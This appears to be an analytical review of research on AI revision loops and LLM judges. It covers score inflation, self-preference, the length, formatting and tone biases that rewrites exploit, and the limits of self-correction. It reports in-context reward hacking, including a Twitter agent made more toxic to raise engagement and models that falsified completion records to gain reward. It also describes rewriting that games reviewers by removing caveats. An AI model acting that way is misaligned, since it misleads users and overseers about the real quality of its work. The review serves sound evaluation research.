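The human graders were 23 native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Three of them graded each essay. No grader saw two versions from the same run, so none could reward an essay for improving on an earlier version.

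GPT-3.5 and people gave the original essays about the same marks, but GPT-3.5 marked the revised ones much higher. In the last round, the human marks fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of marks kept rising only on the conventions item. On the other items, people saw no further improvement after the first revision, and some of their marks dropped in the last few rounds.

GPT-4 also scored its revisions higher than people did, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the study never paired an author with a judge built on a different model.

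In a sample GPT-3.5 run from the paper, adding only a little new text could change the marks. The essay is about a student who learns to inspire a school choral-speaking team instead of just calling practices. The judge marked originality separately.

| Item | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
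| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After revision 1, the judge's feedback was to reflect more deeply on what the experience meant. The author reworded the opening paragraph, added two sentences about trust and leadership at the end, and changed nothing in between. The depth score rose from 7 to 9, although the new sentences mostly restate a point already in the essay.

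Revision 3 is identical to revision 2, yet the judge scored it one point lower for depth and two points lower for details. Some of the drop may be chance, but the judge also had a longer conversation in its context.

### The same weights, but a different judge

The researchers had GPT-3.5 score every essay a second time to separate the effect of the loop from the effect of using a model as a grader. This held-out judge had the same instructions and weights as the first but was given only one essay at a time, without the earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the human scores.

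So a judge with fixed weights was not a fixed judge. Its score depends on the request $x$ and the draft $y_t$, but also on whatever history $h_t$ is in its context window. If $Q(y_t)$ is the human mark, the inflation in round $t$ has two parts:

$$J(x, y_t, h_t) - Q(y_t) = \big[J(x, y_t, h_t) - J(x, y_t)\big] + \big[J(x, y_t) - Q(y_t)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the history, and the second is the judge's error on the text alone. For GPT-3.5, the second bracket stayed small, so most of the inflation came from the history.

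This fits poorly with one explanation from Pan and colleagues, who suggest that author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that the loop drives the essay towards a text that both misjudge. A fresh copy of the model has the same blind spots, yet it did not misjudge the text. Their other hypothesis fits better: as the shared conversation grows, the opening instructions that separate the two roles make up a smaller share of what each role reads. The judge may also have given credit for following its advice. In the sample run, it had asked for reflection and the next draft added some, but a fresh reader would see only two rather general sentences.

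The four context settings give weaker evidence. When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. This suggests that the problem is shared history rather than long history, since a judge that saw three rounds stayed closer to the human scores when the author saw only one. But each setting included only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not show that the two settings differ. The comparison with the fresh judge is more convincing because both judges scored the same essays.

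### Would an empty context fix the judge?

A developer could respond by giving the grader only the request, the rubric and the current draft in every round. The essay experiment supports using such a grader to measure a loop's results, but it did not test using one to guide revisions, because the fresh judge's scores never influenced a revision. If they had, the author would have been working towards whatever a fresh judge rewards, and the judge's scores might not have continued to agree closely with people's.

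Current products differ on this point. Anthropic's Outcomes gives its grader a separate context window, but the grader would still have a history if it kept its earlier verdicts there. LangChain's grader reads the agent's transcript, which makes its situation closer to the essay judge's.

History also affects the scores newer models give, though not always in the direction the essay experiment would suggest. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the models then gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which cut the share of texts they passed by 22 and 14 percentage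 points.

The researchers tried telling the judge to disregard the earlier score in only one case with numerical scores, and it did not reduce the shift. They never showed the judge a high earlier score, so they did not test whether one would inflate the next verdict. The study does show that a judge's history can make it too harsh as well as too generous.

A reviewer with a fresh context can also miss most errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Review in a new session scored 28.6% and found only about 27% of the errors. In the session that had produced the text, a single look scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse, and a second look scored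 21.7%. Song excluded one run after failing to verify its records and describes the remaining runs as unverified, so the small differences deserve little weight.

### Self-bias can grow without a long history

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied loops in which the model saw only the latest text or feedback, and scores still drifted away from quality. Six models each wrote, criticised and rewrote their own output for up to ten rounds. The researchers define *self-bias* as the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality:

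$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}_i] - \theta_i\right),$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's score for output $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true one.

One task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Translations were scored from −25 to 0, losing five points for each major error and one for each minor error. For most of the work, a program measured true quality by comparing each translation with a reference version. As a check, one graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before the first revision and after the tenth.

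| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 2.3 |

The student's marks showed no measurable improvement in any of the three. In the table, more than half of the final bias was there before the loop began. GPT-3.5 overrated its first drafts so heavily that the 25-point scale left little room for the bias to grow.

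In one example, the correct translation is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote that rats without diabetes developed it. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but left the errors about the animals and their diabetes. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 at both the start and the end.

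Part of this drift arises because the loop kept a revision only if the model's own score went up. The score therefore couldn't fall even if the text got worse, and overestimates built up over the rounds (the winner's curse). Xu and colleagues found the same effect without any revision. When the small model LLaMA2-7B picked the best of 32 of its own translations, its self-bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single translation.

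Selection does not fully explain the higher scores, though. In another test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations from a separate system. The paraphrases were worse than the originals by the reference-based measure, yet the models scored them as improvements. The test involved no long history and no rule for keeping the higher score. The models misjudged the text itself, so an empty context would not have helped.

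The same study also recorded real gains. In one task, the model had to use about 30 given words, and a program checked whether every word appeared. GPT-3.5 succeeded on about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. Its own estimate of its progress rose much faster, but revision still helped, probably because a missing word is easy to point out and add. In translation, an automatic measure of fluency also rose while accuracy did not, much as GPT-3.5's essays improved in grammar and little else.

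The human evidence for self-bias is limited, since it comes from one rater, one language pair and two points in the loop. Xu and colleagues also found self-bias in every model they examined, but newer models vary. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 of them on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight were biased towards their own text, nine were biased against it and three were close to neutral. The test involved no revision, so it doesn't show whether a newer model's bias grows over rounds.

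Evidence on whether longer exchanges make self-preference worse is indirect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models preferred their own answers in medical conversations of two to eight turns, but this preference was not consistently stronger in longer conversations. Authorship may also matter less when a correction is clearly right. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) offered models edits that a program had confirmed as fixes. Models rejected 15.3% of fixes to their own drafts, while models that had not written the draft rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study used mid-tier models and simple constraints, such as writing in capitals, so the result may not extend to judgments of style or argument.

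### Harm that the score was never meant to capture

In the essay and translation studies, the judge and the people disagreed about the same criterion. A loop can also do damage when its score is accurate. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter by retrieving its earlier tweets and making the next ones more controversial. Engagement and toxicity both rise.

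The tweets do attract more engagement, so there is no gap between the score and what it measures. The damage is a rise in toxicity, which the score leaves out. If the user also cares about toxicity, true quality has fallen and this counts as reward hacking, but the remedy is different. A more accurate judge would have closed the gap in the essay experiment. The Twitter loop needs a second criterion, because a more accurate measure of engagement would only help the agent find even more provocative tweets. Adding a criterion would not fix the essay judge, which misjudged depth.

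The two problems also need different tests. An evaluator can find a gap by measuring the same criterion with a better method, such as human grading. Finding a side effect is harder, because the evaluator has to think of something outside the criteria to measure, and the possibilities are endless. Alexander Pan and colleagues argue that when feedback drives either problem, tests on a fixed set of inputs miss the worst behaviour because they never include the material that the model's earlier outputs create. They identify two processes behind the side effects. In *output-refinement*, the model reworks what it produces, and in *policy-refinement*, it changes how it goes about the task. Their evidence on toxicity comes from simulated users, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how large the effect would be among real users.

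Feedback can also lead a model to shortcuts that it would almost never find in independent attempts. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), models attempted a task, saw an automated reward, reflected on how to do better, and tried again in the same context window. In one task, the shortcut was to falsify a record of which work was complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, but did in about 2% of runs with reflection. In other models, the rate rose from close to zero to as much as 97%.

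The shortcut appeared in none of GPT-4o-mini's 10,000 independent attempts without reflection, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would take about 67 independent attempts to have a 2% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once.

However, the high percentages are weak evidence about ordinary loops, because McKee-Reid and colleagues used tasks on which a high reward required gaming, and the prompt said that it was too late to finish the work honestly. The experiment shows that reflection can uncover rare shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often a model would take one when honest work also scores well.

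### Newer models, but no human grades for each round

The models in the essay experiment are several generations old. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had people grade every round of a revision loop run with models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies check the judge in other ways, but none fully answers the question.

The closest study to this question is *Vibe Patenting*, in which Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol revise patent drafts for nine inventions over four rounds. When the model received the AI judge's reports, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 at its fastest setting, and from 6.26 to 7.18 when it reasoned at length. A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts. The attorney's overall scores correlated well with the judge's (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the judge's were 1.85 points higher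 on average, a larger difference than the 1.28 points gained at the fastest setting.

Agreement also varied greatly by criterion. The correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures, 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects, and only 0.04 for how well the application would stand up to examination. The low correlation for claims is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the judge's and attorney's marks for them differed by only 0.32 points on average. Correlation can be low when nearly every draft gets nearly the same mark. The study supports using the judge to rank drafts on some criteria, but it doesn't report the attorney's marks round by round, so it can't show whether the attorney would have seen the improvement that the judge saw.

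In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise 30 machine-learning papers five times, including their code and experiments. An AI reviewer guided the revisions without access to earlier drafts or scores, a setup the essay experiment left out. The reviewer's scores rose steadily, and so did those of a second AI reviewer whose verdicts never reached the agent, so the gains were probably not just a quirk of the first reviewer. But the two reviewers could share a weakness, and their scores correlated only moderately with human ratings even on ordinary papers (0.57 and 0.51).

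The agent resolved 128 of 150 criticisms about execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 about the underlying idea. A reader who cares mainly about novelty might therefore see almost no improvement in papers whose scores had clearly risen.

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after revision. People manually checked 22 pairs of papers and found that the revisions had addressed 81 of 174 criticisms that rewriting could fix. This shows that the revisions responded to some of the criticisms, but not that the papers were better overall, since a revision can address a criticism and weaken the argument elsewhere.

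The broadest test of current models has no human grades of the revised work. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) paired seven models as writers and graders in every combination. The writers produced a data analysis and a short paper, then revised both twice. The average score from the grader in the loop rose from 59% to 76%. The six models that had not written a given project gave the final versions an average of 73%. Most of these six-model panels included the grader from the loop, so they were not fully independent. Still, the three-point gap shows no sign of the runaway inflation seen with GPT-3.5.

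On average, a model gave its own final project about 9 points more than the other six models did, but the gap ranged from 37 points more for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7 points less for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of this variation reflects general leniency or strictness, since the models that were generous to themselves tended to be generous to everyone. About half of the score changes between the second and third versions were no larger than the differences when the same grader marked the same project again. A rise of a few points in a single run is therefore very weak evidence of improvement, even by the grader's own standards.

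*COBALT* still found a considerable number of cases of in-context reward hacking when recent coding models received feedback from faulty tests. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that instruction-following answers ended up worse than they began when the judge could not see the constraints the answers had to meet. In both cases, the feedback was wrong or lacked something essential. We still lack human grades to show whether current models also drift when the judge is competent and has all the information it needs.

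## Which weaknesses of a judge do revisions exploit?

When a revision loop drifts from true quality, it moves towards changes that raise the judge's score and are easy for the generator to make. Those changes don't have to raise the score by much. Suppose 30% of the generator's rewrites sound more confident, which adds half a point, and 3% repair a flaw in the argument, which adds a full point. If the two occur independently and the loop keeps the first rewrite that scores higher than the original, that rewrite will sound more confident but leave the flaw in place about nine times in ten.

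A generator can't make some real improvements. Properly strengthening the claim about the bus timetable would take a second trial in term time, which the generator can't run. But it can delete the words about school holidays, which makes the claim look stronger without any new evidence.

Revisions can exploit a judge's bias only if it raises some drafts' scores more than others' and depends on a feature the generator controls. General leniency inflates every draft's score equally, so it doesn't steer the revisions. Judges used to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, but the program sets that order, so rewriting a draft can't exploit this bias. A bias against a feature is as exploitable as a bias towards one, because the generator can remove a feature as easily as add it.

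### Length and formatting

Making an answer longer used to be the standard example of an easy way to get a better verdict from a judge. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same comparisons to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, all instructed to ignore length. They sent each comparison twice unchanged, to measure how often a judge's verdict varied by chance, and then again with one feature altered. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer judges penalized them. Padding the better answer made each of the five switch to the worse one in more than 5% of comparisons beyond the chance rate. The effect of answer order fell from 37 and 21 changed verdicts per hundred for the two older judges to at most 6 for the newer ones.

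Other studies also find that length biases stronger judges less, but they differ on how much bias remains. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a harmless padding text produced a bias of 0.547 in a very small model and about 0.13 in stronger ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds almost no length bias in 21 judges on one set of chat questions, but warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or rubrics.

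In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested how length and formatting affected the same five judges. The answers in each pair had the same content, so an unbiased judge would have called a tie. The formatted answers used markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

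| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, so these readers didn't share most of the judges' preference. All five models are older than the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, and that study did not examine formatting.

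A generator can exploit a judge's preference for formatting only once, because a draft that already has headings and bullet points can't gain them again. The judge's scores would then jump at the first revision instead of climbing steadily.

A preference for short answers is also risky. In the bus example, deleting the caveat makes the summary shorter as well as bolder, so a judge with this preference would reward the deletion too. Soumik's results reduce this concern somewhat, since the judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. But the truncated answers had been cut off mechanically, and a missing caveat is harder to notice.

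### Confidence and tone

Each round of revision can make the wording more confident without adding new evidence. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models rate job interviews with the same technical content but different tones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated 7 of 11 confident candidates as having at least basic competence, but only 2 of 11 hesitant ones. The sample is tiny and the model is old.

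*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how much the probability of each verdict changed. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary judging procedure, 8 to 14 under the most susceptible alternative, and 2 or less under the most resistant one. The choice of judging procedure can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Newer judges are still sensitive to tone in general. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges reacted at least as strongly as the older ones. They also reacted at least as strongly to invented citations, but in a different way. Older judges trusted an answer more if it cited a source, while the newer ones often rejected the better answer when it included a fake citation. This may be sound judgement, because some of the citations were implausible.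 Part of the reaction to tone may also be justified, because the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear.

### The judge's own style

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models did this, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. The preference persisted without a rubric and weakened slightly when the judges knew which model had written each answer.

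Comparing ranks for the same answer rules out the possibility that a model wrote better answers. It doesn't show that the judge was responding to style, because a model judging its own answer also has the same blind spots it had when writing it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues for a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Without that comparison, ordinary confusion over a hard question can look like self-preference.

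Familiar wording explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that a judge found about equally predictable, word by word. Among the most predictable answers, the measure of self-preference (1 means no preference) was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the coding benchmark, it rose to 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own.

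Self-preference affects a loop less than these figures suggest. If one model writes every draft, all the drafts get roughly the same bonus, so the bonus barely changes which one the judge chooses. The exception is a loop that starts from a person's text. Each rewrite replaces some of that person's phrasing with the model's, so the score can rise even if nothing else improves.

### Text that seems to answer a criticism

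A revision may raise the score with text that only appears to supply what a critique asked for. In the essay experiment, two general sentences satisfied the judge.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) isolates a related effect in judges that assess answers about images, by changing only the explanation beside the answer. A plausible explanation shifted the verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive text did. A generator can therefore mislead a judge with an ordinary explanation of a wrong answer, even if the explanation isn't written to persuade. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers can credit a paper with resolving a limitation when the paper only appears to address it.

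### Rewriting papers without changing the research

Scientific papers make a good test of these weaknesses, because a researcher can keep the experiments fixed and change only the prose. If a reviewer then rates the science more highly, the new wording must have caused the higher rating.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, took 60 random submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A language model received each paper with an AI review of it and rewrote the paper once, with the stated goal of raising its score. Four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models gave 24 conditions. The average score rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

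The researchers then counted words and found that emphatic ones such as "strong" and "robust" had become more common, but so had cautious ones such as "may" and "suggests". They describe most of the more substantial edits as invented, for instance new interpretations of results, which the experiments did not support. This could explain why both kinds of word increased, since speculative claims naturally use "may" and "suggests". The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between their openings rising by 6.5%.

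GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than the Claude reviewer did. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference, because GPT models had done the rewriting. But no other company's model rewrote the papers, so the GPT reviewers may respond more to any rewriting.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran a larger and better controlled experiment. They chose 120 ICLR submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human rating. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper twelve times, pushing one of six features up or down while trying to preserve the science. Five AI reviewers scored the results under a standard and a strict set of instructions. The average changes from the original score, also on a ten-point scale, were:

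| Feature of the writing | Turned up | Turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Rewriting papers in both directions, such as with more or less emphasis on favourable evidence, shows that reviewers weren't simply rewarding any rewrite. The average change across all twelve kinds of rewrite was close to zero. Direction mattered most for how a paper presented its evidence, novelty and scope. Putting more rather than less emphasis on favourable evidence raised the chance of a score of 6 or above by 13 percentage points, while elaborate vocabulary had almost no effect.

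For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than assertive wording raised them. A generator that starts with a carefully qualified draft can therefore raise its score a good deal by removing the qualifications, even if it adds no boasts.

The reviewers also tended to give credit under the wrong criterion. They marked presentation, soundness and contribution separately, and in most configurations the overall score moved more closely with soundness or contribution than with presentation. If clearer prose had earned the extra marks, presentation should have moved most. Under strict instructions not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to the rewriting.

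These tendencies vary by judge. Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower scores to most kinds of rewrite, whether they strengthened or weakened a feature. When the rewriters strengthened all six features together, Opus 4.8's scores rose by 0.29 points under the standard instructions and 0.46 under the strict ones, while GPT-5.5's rose by less than 0.05 under either. Emphasizing the evidence alone had raised Opus's scores more, by 0.32 and 0.56 respectively, so the gains from exploiting separate weaknesses don't simply add up.

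The reviewers also did not favour rewrites by a related model. Every reviewer, including GPT-5.5, scored the combined rewrites by Opus slightly higher than those by GPT-5.5. This weakens the case that self-preference caused the gains that Baumann and colleagues saw.

Under the standard instructions, a second round of the combined rewrite raised the gain for Opus from 0.29 to 0.41, and a third round added little. Showing the rewriter a review before its second pass didn't help. Those papers scored on average 0.04 points lower than papers that had a second pass without feedback. The instructions for the pass with feedback also told the rewriter to tone down anything the review called overstated, which may have cancelled some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a generator can find much of what raises a judge's scores without reading the judge's criticism.

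The main weakness of both experiments is that no people graded the rewritten papers. Li and colleagues asked the rewriters to preserve the science, but their automatic checks covered only items such as citations, figures and code. Some rewrites may have changed the meaning of a result, and others may have explained the result better.

### Better communication or exploitation?

The extra 0.45 points may be deserved, because clearer writing is a real improvement and clarity was one of the criteria that Baumann and colleagues gave their reviewers. They reply that the rewrites added no experiments, aimed at the reviewer's preferences and had no human oversight. All of this is true, but it doesn't show that the higher scores were undeserved, since a rewrite that aims at a score can still help the reader.

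Better communication brings readers' opinion of the work closer to what the evidence supports, whether that raises or lowers it, while exploitation raises their opinion without making it more accurate. By this standard, only the first revision of the bus summary was better communication.

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that heavy optimization can improve communication. The system searches for a rubric whose scores predict how many citations a paper has a year after it becomes public. It then revises a paper for up to 120 iterations to raise its rubric score, continuing from the best version so far. The developers told the rewriter to change only the presentation, and they blocked edits to tables.

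Revisions were counted as improvements if they raised the predicted score, and scores rose considerably. With OpenAI's o3 model, borderline papers gained 3.33 points on the rubric, compared with 1.46 without the repeated search. Papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected gained 2.98 points, almost as much as the borderline ones, although their experiments were no better than before.

Unlike the two rewriting experiments, this one included a human evaluation. For each of 364 papers, three researchers or engineers who had PhDs in relevant fields, or were working towards them, compared the original with the revision without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%), and about 74% of individual votes favored it. So a long search against a model's rubric can produce papers that experts prefer to the originals.

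However, the experts gave only an overall preference, so it's unclear why they preferred the revisions. People, too, can prefer a more confident account of the same results. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the revisions left the science unchanged. They also report human preferences only for finished revisions, so it's unclear whether the experts would have liked a version from the tenth iteration just as much.

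Predicted citations are also a problematic target because a rubric can predict citations well among papers that people wrote in the ordinary way and still be a poor guide to rewriting them. Suppose papers that state their contribution in one sentence get more citations because a strong contribution is easy to state. Adding such a sentence to a weak paper would raise its score without making it more useful. Zhao and colleagues themselves cite Goodhart's law and warn that both people and AI systems may game the measure.

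Two experiments would help distinguish better communication from exploitation of the judge, but none of the three studies ran either. In the first, readers would see either the original or the revision and answer factual questions about the methods, the results and their limits. If the revision communicates better, its readers would answer more questions correctly. In the second, researchers would plant a serious flaw in a paper before the rewrite. The flaw should be easier to find if the rewrite made the paper clearer, but harder if it exploited the judge by hiding the flaw or distracting from it.

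Li and colleagues' results offer a partial test. The combined rewrite raised the scores of papers in the lowest human rating band by 0.28 on average, but those of papers rated 6 to 7 by only 0.10. If the rewrites had only improved communication, strong papers should have gained more, because clearer writing reveals merits that a reviewer had missed and sometimes exposes the faults of weak papers. This doesn't prove exploitation, since strong papers may have had less room to rise.

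### When a judge misses the fix a user asked for

A judge that rewards the wrong changes can also reject the right ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted faults in answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics. One kind of fault was a missing crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every account. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining the fix and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from users' conversations.

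They then looked at the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the judge, compared the two revisions and should always have preferred the fixed one.

| Source of the fault | Model that revised the answer | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 55% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 81% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 34% |
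| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 54% |

The remaining verdicts were either ties or preferences for the answer that was still wrong. The judge did better with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, probably because a strong judge could more easily spot the faults that Qwen3-8B couldn't correct. The faults that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't correct were also difficult for the judge. This is a particular problem for loops with closely matched generators and judges, because the judge is least reliable on the errors that the generator can't correct alone.

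Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favours stylistic changes over substance. According to a model that classified the edits, feedback led to relatively more changes of content and fewer of style, which fits that explanation. But they did not vary the style while keeping the correction constant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the judge missed corrections than that style was the reason. In a simpler test with the original and faulty answers side by side, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. This suggests it could usually detect a fault when little else differed, although that test also included easier faults.

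The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted faults. A model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and the researchers compared some of its decisions with human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real complaints. The 34% figure may therefore include many revisions that the model wrongly counted as fixes.

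The judge in these comparisons was given the user's request but not the complaint, so it had to find the fault on its own. The model that checked the fixes was given the explanation, and on planted faults it agreed well with people. A loop that revises in response to a user's complaint should therefore include that complaint in the judge's input, or the judge may discard the one revision that did what the user asked.

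## Does the damage come from gaming the judge or from revising at all?

A revision loop can make a draft worse even when the generator isn't gaming the judge. In *exploitation*, the generator raises the score without fixing anything. In *wrong feedback*, the judge marks something correct as a problem, and the generator changes it. In *accidental damage*, the generator spoils something correct that the judge's feedback gave it no reason to change.

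In the bus timetable example, dropping the caveat about the school holidays was exploitation. Wrong feedback would occur if a judge without access to the memo gave the trial's length as six months, and the generator changed a correct "six weeks" to match. Accidental damage would occur if the generator swapped the two delay figures by mistake while shortening a sentence. The informed reader would mark down all three summaries, but the remedies differ. Exploitation calls for a judge that is harder to fool, wrong feedback for a judge that is given the memo, and accidental damage for fewer or smaller edits.

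The most useful control is *bare revision*. The generator receives its own draft and an instruction to revise it, but no feedback, and no judge chooses between the versions. Exploitation and wrong feedback both need a judge, so any loss under bare revision is accidental damage. If $Q_0$ is the average true quality of the first drafts, the change over a full loop splits into two parts:

$$Q_{\text{loop}} - Q_0 = \big[Q_{\text{bare}} - Q_0\big] + \big[Q_{\text{loop}} - Q_{\text{bare}}\big].$$

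The first bracket is the effect of revising at all, and the second is the additional effect of the judge. If the judge makes the draft worse, checking whether its complaints were true and whether it scored the worse draft higher helps explain why.

The brackets are net effects, not exact amounts of each kind of damage. Feedback usually leads to more editing, which creates more chances for accidental damage. But when the judge finds no fault, the generator may leave the draft alone, whereas an instruction to revise without feedback makes it reconsider every draft.

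Experimenters often leave out a control for the effect of revising itself. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026), an experiment on generating ideas, added a content-free revision condition later because none of its original conditions separated the effect of feedback from that of revising.

### Revising without a judge

The best-known evidence that revision can hurt comes from models that checked their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, then rose to 41.8% after the second.

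When asked to reconsider its answers to common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong ones to right. The researchers suggest that several options in such a question look plausible, so the request nudges the model towards another one. The procedure isn't quite bare revision, because the model critiques its answer before revising it, but there was no score for it to exploit.

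Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found two flaws in them. The first is that some studies had used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right. Accuracy can't fall under that rule, and GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

The other flaw was an incomplete first prompt. On a writing task from the Self-Refine study, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 in a rerun with the original prompts. When the first prompt included the full requirements, the first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. At least part of the original gain therefore came from giving the model requirements that the first prompt had left out.

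These models are several generations old. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a similar test on 29 models with publicly available weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Much depends on how good the first answers are. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $h$ the share of right answers that revision spoils, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The change in accuracy is

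$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h,$$

which is positive only if $a$ is below $r/(r+h)$. In one of Zhang's tests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 19% of its right ones. It gained 25.5 points because it had started with only 17% right. At those rates, revision stops helping once 65% of first answers are right, and a model that started at 95% would lose about 16 points. A stronger model would probably spoil a smaller share, but it also has fewer errors to repair.

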